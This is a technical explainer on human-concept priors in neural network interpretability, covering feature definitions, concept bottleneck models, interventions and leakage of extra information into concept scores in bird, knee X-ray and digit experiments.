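# Building human concepts into what counts as a feature of a neural network

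## What a feature is, and where human categories enter

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. A network for identifying birds takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs the name of a species, computing many thousands of numbers in between. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. Much of their work concerns features, which are properties of the input, such as the blue of a wing, that a network represents internally and can use.

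Some interpretability methods require, before anyone has looked at the model, that a network's meaningful features match concepts, which are categories that people already have and can name or recognise, such as "striped wing" or "bone spur". This requirement is a human concept prior. It lets a birder or a radiologist read the result, but its effect on the network is harder to tell. It may make the model's categories more like people's, or it may only keep other features out of the explanation while the model still uses them.

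### Activations, layers and directions

The bird network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear rule (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the new list on. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron.

A list of d activations is also a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with activations 2 and 1, and the direction for blue plumage were (0.6, 0.8). The amount of blue plumage in the activations would then be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that gives that neuron a weight of 1 and every other neuron a weight of 0.

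In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. If blue plumage has strength x₁ and direction W₁, and a long beak has strength x₂ and direction W₂, a photograph showing both contributes x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activations. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold a great many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

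Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, tested the idea on photographs of real birds. They took activations from CLIP, an image model trained on pictures paired with text, and used them to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Each item has its own direction, and one of the 24,576 items responded to blue feathers. Stevens and colleagues lowered its value for a photograph of a blue jay, converted the result back into activations and ran the rest of the classifier. The classification changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. One hand-picked example proves little about the other 24,575 items, but changing the item's value gave evidence that the classifier relies on its direction, which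 observing a correlation with blue feathers would not have shown.

The word "feature" causes some confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things that researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points to a different ambiguity, which is that people use the word both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it encodes, such as blueness. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Disputes about human concepts are about content, because a direction is not human or alien in itself, but the property it encodes may be one that people have a word for or one that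 they have never noticed.

### Two datasets: birds and knees

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, is one of two image collections that recur in research on named concepts. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* how they gathered the pictures from Flickr and had online crowdworkers label each one with the positions of 15 body parts and with 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of which are for belly colour.

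The attribute labels are noisy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, observed that some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, and they cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Later work on concept models mostly uses this version of the labels.

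A drawback of the vote is that even a crow photographed with its wings out of view is now labeled "black wings". Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the voted labels match each image's original labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Caltech also warns that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which many vision networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

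The other collection comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The network predicts a four-level severity grade for arthritis from an X-ray. The ten concepts are signs that radiologists use to assign the grade. Two describe narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. The other eight describe bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) on the inner and outer sides of the thighbone and shinbone. Koh and colleagues left out cysts and several other signs because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked them.

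Radiologists assessed each knee individually, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. In the voted version of CUB, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can get every concept right, including those that describe the wings, without looking at the wings.

### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and were careful not to commit themselves fully to any.

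The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. One problem is that every neuron in an untrained network would then represent a feature before the network had learned anything, because neurons with random weights still compute functions of the input. Elhage and colleagues object instead that the definition cannot distinguish "cat" and "car", which look to them like features, from "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two.

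One could instead define a feature as the presence of a human-understandable concept in the input. This definition fits the examples that got researchers interested, such as neurons for curves or dog snouts, and it is still in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the term to any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept.

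Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to adopt this definition because of cases like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. Under the definition, that structure is not a feature today, but it would become one if a chemist worked it out next year, even though the network's weights had not changed. It is strange for a fact about a network to depend on what chemists know. A defender could reply that "understandable" means understandable in principle, but then it is no longer clear what the definition rules out.

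The definition is also too easy to satisfy. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights. Blue photographs, for example, already differ from others in their pixel values, so a neuron with random weights may respond differently to them. That neuron would match a human concept even though the network had learned nothing.

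The definition that Elhage and colleagues had in mind while writing does not mention people. A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors keep appearing in capable vision models, so a curve is a feature, and so is an unknown chemical structure if large protein models keep finding it. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular. One reader of this literature was more critical, writing in a forum question titled *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* that the definition avoids the human-centred bias but leaves open what a large enough network will devote a neuron to.

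The definition doesn't say how large a model must be to count as "sufficiently large," and the features it picks out can depend on the answer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, and in the larger ones it splits into neurons for specific cars. So "car" is a feature if we go by a small model, but if we go by a large one, the features are particular kinds of car, which a still larger model might divide again.

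Human judgement is also needed to establish that a neuron represents only one property, because someone has to decide what counts as one property. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, acknowledge that this choice can affect whether a neuron is judged to have one meaning or several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a language-model neuron that pushes the output towards the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the John to whom the fourth Gospel is attributed. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its effect on the output.

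This is a reason to keep the working definition of a feature minimal, though it doesn't settle what a feature is. On that definition, a feature is a property that the network represents and can use, and whether humans can understand it is a separate question to check.

### Where the human prior can enter

Researchers can train a network so that its features match human concepts. To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, add a penalty to the training objective when those neurons depart from the human labels, and compute the final answer from that layer alone. Prototype networks also build a human style of explanation into the architecture. They compare a new image with stored examples, which users see as patches of training photographs. In both cases, the prior affects the network's weights.

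A researcher can also leave the network unchanged and search it afterwards for a list of concepts. One such method, testing with concept activation vectors, looks for a direction in activation space associated with a concept people have specified, such as "striped". The search cannot find concepts that are missing from the list. It can also fail to find a listed concept because, as Koh and colleagues note, the network may never have learned it.

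The prior is easiest to overlook when it enters last, as researchers choose which discovered features to keep and label. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts, but Stevens and colleagues found their blue-feather item by exploring the dictionary by hand. They selected a patch of wing, called up the images that most strongly activated the same items, and judged what those images had in common. Researchers are likely to leave an item unnamed if its images have nothing obvious in common.

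Stevens and colleagues found such a case in DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without text. CLIP had an item for Brazil, active on the flag and on views of Rio de Janeiro, and they looked for its counterpart in DINOv2. The best candidate responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. They concluded that it does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols. That seems right, but it leaves open what the item does detect and whether that matters to anything the model does.

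*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that sparse autoencoders do not yield a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Williams and colleagues add that the number of features depends on the settings researchers choose, with no principled basis for choosing among the resulting dictionaries. Researchers could therefore prefer whichever dictionary is easiest to interpret.

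A prior's possible effects depend on when it is introduced. A requirement imposed during training can change what the network computes, so it might bring the model's categories closer to people's. A list or a set of labels applied to a finished network affects only what people report about it.

### Faithful and human-aligned

An explanation of a model is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's computation used. A model is human-aligned if its categories, similarities or errors resemble people's. These are different properties, but they are easy to confuse because an explanation in familiar words can make the model seem to work in familiar ways.

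A well-known classifier of huskies and wolves can be explained faithfully even though it is not human-aligned. In its training photographs, one of the two animals appeared mostly against snow, and the classifier learned to go by the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is therefore faithful, but people who know dogs don't tell the two animals apart by the background.

Conversely, a bird classifier's categories can match a birder's while explanations based on them are unfaithful. The classifier might report "striped wing" for exactly the birds a birder would describe that way, but base that label partly on other parts of the bird. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) mapped which pixels influenced the "wing pattern" score in two concept bottleneck models, using images where both models got the concept right. The maps highlighted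 the entire bird. If they are accurate, an explanation that credits the wing is unfaithful, even though a birder would accept it. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that pixel maps may be a poor way to test this. Saralajew and colleagues instead built a model that computes each score from small patches of the image, and found that it used the head in place of the wing and the tail.

### How much a score can carry

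Concept models usually give each concept a graded number, called a soft score, such as 0.93 for "black wing". Rounding it to yes or no produces a hard score. If two crows have soft scores of 0.93 and 0.71, both get a hard score of yes, and the difference between them is lost. A later layer can still use that difference if it receives the soft scores.

Mutual information is a way of putting numbers on this. It measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average, and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Toss two fair coins separately. Seeing the first leaves the second exactly as uncertain as before, so their mutual information is zero. Now suppose that somebody lays down the second coin to match the first. Seeing one settles the other, and the mutual information is one bit. If the coins match only nine times in ten, it comes to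 about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A at the start and H(A | B) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning B. For the coins that match nine times in ten, this is 1 − 0.47. A second coin that always shows the opposite face also shares one full bit with the first. Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, whatever the reason.

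For trained networks, researchers usually have to estimate the quantity, as *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) does for models of birds and knees, among others. But some limits follow from arithmetic. If all 200 species in CUB are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A hard, yes-or-no score carries at most one bit. Eight such scores allow 256 combinations, so they could in principle identify any species, and CUB has 112 scores. A soft score is limited only by the computer's numerical precision, so a single number labelled "black wing" could encode the species in its decimals.

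## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the input and computes its answer from those predictions alone. Researchers were already using this idea in 2009, before it had this name. Kumar and colleagues used named attributes to verify faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals, including kinds missing from the training photographs. For example, a system that can detect stripes and hooves can identify a zebra from a description. Koh and colleagues recount that networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and attributes remained popular mainly for tasks with few training examples.

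Koh and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks in 2020 and gave it its present name. The literature has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, two from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

Let x be the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, c the true values of k concepts, and y the correct answer. The model chains two functions:

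ŷ = f(g(x)).

The concept predictor g turns the input into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f turns those scores into an answer, ŷ. Since f has no other input, all its information about the photograph passes through these k numbers, which is why the layer is called a bottleneck. Concept accuracy is how well ĉ matches c, and task accuracy is how well ŷ matches y. People have to supply concept labels for training, but not for new photographs.

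Training uses two penalties, or losses. The task loss L_Y measures errors in the answer, and the concept loss L_C adds up the errors in the k scores. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them.

- **Independent training** fits the two functions separately. It chooses g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). During training f receives only the true concept labels, and it meets predicted scores for the first time when the finished model runs.
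- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to the predicted scores by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to g's weaknesses. If g often misses bone spurs, f can give that score less weight.
- **Joint training** fits both functions at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count. When λ is zero, the network is trained as an ordinary network, with nothing pushing it to match the concepts. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, g can move a concept score away from the human label when doing so reduces the task loss by more than it increases the weighted concept loss.

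The training scheme affects how strictly the model keeps to human concepts. An independently trained f learns only from labels, so it cannot learn to use any other information that the scores carry. A sequentially trained f can learn to use this extra information, but only joint training rewards g for supplying it.

### One photograph, from pixels to species

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a small model that uses six concepts to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Three of those concepts, with invented numbers, are enough to show the arithmetic.

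Suppose that g reduces a colour photograph of a Savannah sparrow, 299 by 299 pixels or 268,203 numbers, to three scores: 0.20 for "warm-coloured eyebrow", 0.30 for "warm-coloured chest" and 0.10 for "striped chest". The last score is wrong, because the chest is plainly striped. To score the evidence for a Savannah sparrow, f gives the striped chest a weight of 3 and each warm colour a weight of −2. The total is 3 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.20 − 2 × 0.30 = −0.7. The logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, turns this into a 33% chance of a Savannah sparrow, so the model predicts "Le Conte's".

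A user who notices the stripes can replace 0.10 with 1 and run f again. The total becomes 3 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 2.0, the probability rises to 88%, and the answer changes to "Savannah". This replacement is called an intervention, and it changes no weights and no other scores. It also explains the original error, because the model would have given the right species if it had scored the chest as striped.

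An intervention changes a concept's value in the model, but the concept need not cause the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a "swelling" score could still improve the predicted grade, because f can use swelling as a clue.

In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives each score as a logit, the unbounded number that the logistic function converts into a probability. A probability of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues insert the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that this rule has no basis in probability theory. A proper rule would start from how the logits are distributed among birds that have the concept,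 which an ordinary bottleneck model does not specify.

### What Koh and colleagues found

The original experiment used bird photographs from CUB and knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. In both cases, g was an image network pretrained on ImageNet. For birds, f was a single linear layer, and for knees it was a small three-layer network. The standard model had the same architecture but no concept loss. To compare how well it represented the concepts, Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are simple models that predict each concept from the trained network's activations.

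| Training | Species error, birds | Concept error, birds | Grade error, knees | Concept error, knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical size of a mistake. Grades run from 0 to 3, and the concept errors are in standard deviations.

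On the knee task, the sequential model did slightly better than the standard model and needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. On the bird task, error was 6.5 percentage points higher than the standard model's with independent training and 2.4 points higher with joint training. The joint model's advantage over the other bottleneck models is hard to interpret, because joint training can improve concept detection but can also adjust the concept scores to help predict the species.

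The low concept error rates on birds are misleading because only about one label in ten is a yes, so a model that always answered no would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The F1 score is more informative because it takes into account both missed concepts and false alarms. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes, so training with the concepts made them easier to read from the network.

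The knee task also suited the method unusually well because the grade is based on these signs, and the data made the match between signs and grade even closer. Patients had been assessed for signs other than joint-space narrowing only if at least one knee reached a certain grade at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting the missing values to zero. The concepts then could not separate most knees in the two lowest grades, so the team merged those grades.

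### Correcting the scores

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were correct, as one would expect of an f trained on true labels, though it was slightly worse with no corrections. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01 on the knee data, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's scores were too far from the concepts for the true values to be useful to f.

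For birds, the answer to one question determines a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours. Koh and colleagues corrected the 28 groups in random order, and accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. They call the result optimistic because it assumes that experts make no mistakes and that each bird matches its species' labels. The corrections came from labels chosen by vote for each species, so each correction also gave the model part of the species' description.

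In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) chose which concepts to ask a person about by how uncertain each concept score was, how much the answer could change the prediction, and the cost of asking. With five questions, their method gained 5–10% in accuracy over competing strategies on bird images, knee X-rays and chest X-rays.

These experiments used stored labels in place of people. Bogani and colleagues had people classify either sparrows or possibly fraudulent emails, with 705 participants in the final samples. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts that the participant could change. Accuracy on sparrows was 73% without help, 79% with the answer alone, 82% with concepts added, and 83% when participants could change the concepts. The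 differences among the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.

About a third of those who could change the concepts never did. The rest were 86% accurate on sparrows, significantly better than the answer-only group, but they had chosen to make changes and may have been more careful anyway. Participants used the feature sensibly, since the whole interactive group changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5% of the right ones. With emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, changing the concepts did not improve accuracy. A person can help the model by correcting visible concepts such as a striped chest, but the benefit is much less certain than the simulations suggest.

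### Changing the background

A standard bird network may identify a species by its usual background, just as the husky classifier relied on snow. Koh and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck discourages this. They cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. During training, each species had its own kind of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so robins might appear on grass instead.

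The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, for example, so the training photographs show black wings against many backgrounds, and the background is a poor predictor of whether a bird has them.

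This is evidence that the requirement can change what a network uses, as well as how people describe it. The change was limited, since the bottleneck models still got almost half the birds wrong. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test. If one of the concepts had been "near water", the bottleneck would have offered less protection.

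### Concepts without human labels

Labelling every training image with concepts is expensive, and few datasets come with concept labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid labelling them all by starting from a trained network. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, which can come from a different dataset. They find the direction in activation space that best separates the two sets and score new images along it. A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, then computes the answer from the scores.

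CLIP can make even those examples unnecessary. It places images and phrases in the same space, so the position of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept's direction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the original network was right 70.1% of the time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from labelled images and 60.0% with 527 concepts expressed in words. They found CLIP less dependable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

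Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also automated the choice of concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter in recognising each class, then discarded phrases that were too long, too close to a class name, nearly synonymous with another phrase, or barely detectable by CLIP in the training images. They trained one unit per phrase so that its activations across the training images followed CLIP's scores for that phrase, and dropped units that followed the scores poorly. A sparse final layer used 25 to 35 concepts per class. The bird model had 211 concepts and was right 74.3% of the time, against 76.7% for a standard network. On ImageNet, a model with 4,505 concepts was right 72.0% of the time, against 76.1% for a standard network.

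Later work has applied this method to medicine. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a version for detecting collapsed lungs, in which GPT-4o proposes the concepts and an image-text model trained on medical images scores them.

In these methods, the score for a concept such as "red belly" depends on what CLIP associates with the phrase, rather than on a crowdworker's judgment of the bird. Without human labels, concept accuracy also cannot be measured directly. Wang and Paschke (2026) note in *Concept Flow Models* that with enough concepts, even irrelevant ones can support accurate predictions. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead selects a small set of learned concepts for each task, without human labels or an image-text model. An automated agent then names them, so human vocabulary is used only in this last step.

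### Letting more information through

If the list leaves out something the task needs, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. One remedy is a residual pathway, a set of unnamed units that carry information to the output beside the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first fit the concept model, freeze it, and then add a second predictor r, which works from the network's full activations h:

ŷ = f(ĉ) + r(h).

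With the labelled concepts on CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, but the concept scores no longer determine the answer. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested hybrid models that trained named and unnamed units together, and found that correcting concepts had little effect on the models' accuracy.

Their own design gives each concept more room. It computes two vectors for every concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, and a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

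p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If p is 0.1 for white wings and a user can see that the wings are white, the user can set p to 1, which replaces the mixture with c⁺. During training, the method makes such corrections at random a quarter of the time, so that the model learns to respond to them. In a test on celebrity faces with only six concepts, the design was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts, and it responded well to corrections.

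A vector can hold much more information than a single score, however. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "has white wings" also grouped birds of the same species together. Their model tolerated a few deliberately wrong corrections, and they suggest this may be because the wrong vector still carried information about the task. This helps when users make mistakes, but it also means that the concept's stated value only partly determines the model's answer.

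Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on such extra channels. They replace the channel's content with something unrelated to the current input and count how often the answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts sufficed. Much of this dependence was avoidable, since a training penalty for relying on the channel raised the scores considerably. In one comparison on faces, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

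### The argument for the bottleneck

The claim that concept scores explain a model's answer is usually based on three premises: the answer depends only on the scores, each score measures the concept it is named after, and the concept set is complete.

In a plain bottleneck model, the first premise holds by design, because f takes only the concept scores as input. It fails when a residual pathway lets other information reach the prediction. Models with concept embeddings satisfy it only loosely, since the answer depends on whole vectors while the user sees one probability per concept. Even in a plain model, people may be unable to follow how f combines the scores. Anyone can inspect the weights of the bird model's linear layer, but the knee model's three-layer network can't be explained as simply.

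Nothing in the architecture guarantees the second premise. The concept loss rewards a score from which the concept can be recovered, but does not penalise the score for carrying other information. Researchers call this extra information leakage. Almudévar and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and the concept would still be recoverable from it. Koh and colleagues argue that perfect concept accuracy on all possible inputs would align the scores with the concepts, but a test set covers only some inputs, and on CUB a model can pass it by recognising the species.

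A list of concepts is complete for a task if, once the concepts are known, the image gives no further information about the answer. Knab and colleagues write this as y ⊥ x | c. Completeness is plausible for knees, where the concepts come close to defining the grade, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat CUB's 112 attributes as complete. It is impossible in their test on faces, because six yes-or-no concepts allow only 64 combinations and there were 256 classes.

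Even a complete list of concepts may not be enough for a simple f to predict the answer. Debot and Marra give the example of an answer that is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but no linear layer can compute it from them, so a model with a linear f and a residual pathway would have to use the pathway to be accurate.

The explanation does not strictly need the third premise, completeness. If the answer depends only on the scores and each score carries only its concept, the scores explain the answer however short the list is. A short list only makes the model less accurate. Completeness matters because, when the list is incomplete, joint training can reduce the task loss by encoding the missing information in the concept scores. If a bottleneck model has an obviously incomplete list but performs as well as an unrestricted network, its scores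 probably contain this extra information.

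## Leakage: concept scores that carry more than the concept

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images. Its concepts are features that pathologists routinely read from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers that. During training, the model can improve its recommendations by letting signs of spread influence the "tumour grade" score, which is a form of leakage. A doctor will still read the score as a grade, and correcting it will also erase the information about spread.

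### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Black wings are evidence that a bird is a crow, and birds with black wings often have black tails, so even a "black wing" score without leakage should give some information about the species and about the "black tail" score. Parisini and colleagues therefore count only the excess information as leakage. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept gives more information about the label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when two predicted concepts give more information about each other than the true ones do.

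Training produces task leakage because it directly improves the model's answers. Inter-concept leakage can also help, by compensating for poorly detected concepts. For example, if a model detects black tails badly, the label predictor can recover part of what it needs from a wing score that also contains information about the tail.

### Knees, one concept at a time

To expose task leakage, Margeloiu and colleagues trained bottleneck models on the knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of the ten concepts. They compared these models with predictions of the arthritis grade made from the radiologists' own reading of the same concept. One sign of arthritis is a fairly weak predictor of the overall grade, so a model restricted to it should predict the grade about as badly as the radiologists' reading does.

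| Source of the prediction | Grade error, one concept | Grade error, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models did far better than the true concept allows. The best of them had an error of 0.44 with a single concept, almost the same as the 0.42 that the joint model reached with all ten. The score labelled as one sign of arthritis therefore carried most of the predictive information in the whole list. Margeloiu and colleagues weighted concept errors as Koh and colleagues did (λ = 1), and they note that the result depends on this choice.

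They describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the true concept, because neither kind trains the concept predictor to predict the grade. That is broadly right, but the sequential models were slightly better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and equal for the other. A score that carried only the concept should not do better than the concept itself. The explanation may be innocent, since a graded score can record the size of a bone spur more finely than the radiologist's reading, which has only a few levels. Still, the gap suggests that keeping the grade away from the concept predictor does not stop leakage completely.

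### A majority of three

The knee test shows that leakage happens, but nobody knows exactly how much information the X-ray contains beyond each concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an artificial task in which one can calculate how accurately the concepts alone can predict the label.

In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, x, y and z are independent random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The label is yes if at least two are positive. The network's inputs are seven quantities computed from the numbers, such as x + sin x. The natural concepts are "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive", but Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck model with units for only the first two.

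The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Counting the eight equally likely combinations of signs gives the best possible AUC from two yes-or-no concepts.

| Signs of x and y | Yes cases (of 4) | No cases (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 2 | 0 |
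| One positive, one negative | 2 | 2 |
| Both negative | 0 | 2 |

The best ranking puts the top row first and the bottom row last. Now pick one yes case and one no case at random. The yes case ranks higher unless both come from the middle row, which happens with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and then they tie. So

AUC = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

An ordinary network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly this value. The bottleneck model reached 0.999.

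The bottleneck model's accuracy also points to leakage. It got more than 90%, but the best possible accuracy from the two concepts is 75%, because half of the cases are certain and the other half are a coin toss. Mahinpei and colleagues put this limit at about 83%, but their network on the true concepts also got 75%.

The missing information about z had gone into the two named scores. Each predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, although x and y are independent of z. Both scores still predicted their own concepts well, at 0.97 and 0.98, so checking concept accuracy would have raised little suspicion.

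Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a model with units for all three concepts, so no score had to carry information about another concept. Each score still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, where independent concepts should give 0.5. Leakage can therefore occur even when the list of concepts is complete, though an incomplete list makes it worse.

### Leakage without joint training

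In both examples, joint training rewarded the concept predictor for helping to predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether sequential training, which removes that reward, is enough to stop leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and every 5 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so a classifier given their true values could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%. The team trained a concept predictor, froze it, and trained a second network to do the task using only the predictor's two scores. That network classified 69% of the test digits correctly.

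The reason is geometric. The last step of a typical concept predictor multiplies the activations h by weights w and adds a constant b, which gives the logit

z = w · h + b.

The predictor outputs yes when z is positive and no when it is negative, so the boundary is at z = 0. An image's distance from that boundary is |z| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A hard score records only which side of the boundary the image is on, while a soft score also records how far away it is. Two digits can both be plainly not a 4 and still lie at different distances from the boundary, and the label predictor can use that difference.

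Mahinpei and colleagues looked at the direction along which their digit images varied most. An image's position along this direction was enough on its own to predict whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position and the "is a 5" score −0.67, so the two scores roughly preserved the position.

Each additional score preserves more information about the input. Two soft scores with different straight boundaries locate a point on a plane exactly, whatever the scores are called, just as the distances to two adjoining walls give a person's position in a room.

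The concepts do not need names. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated the side on which an image fell as a "concept", though it had no human meaning. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
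|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that saw all the pixels reached 99%. With enough soft scores, most of the image gets through the bottleneck.

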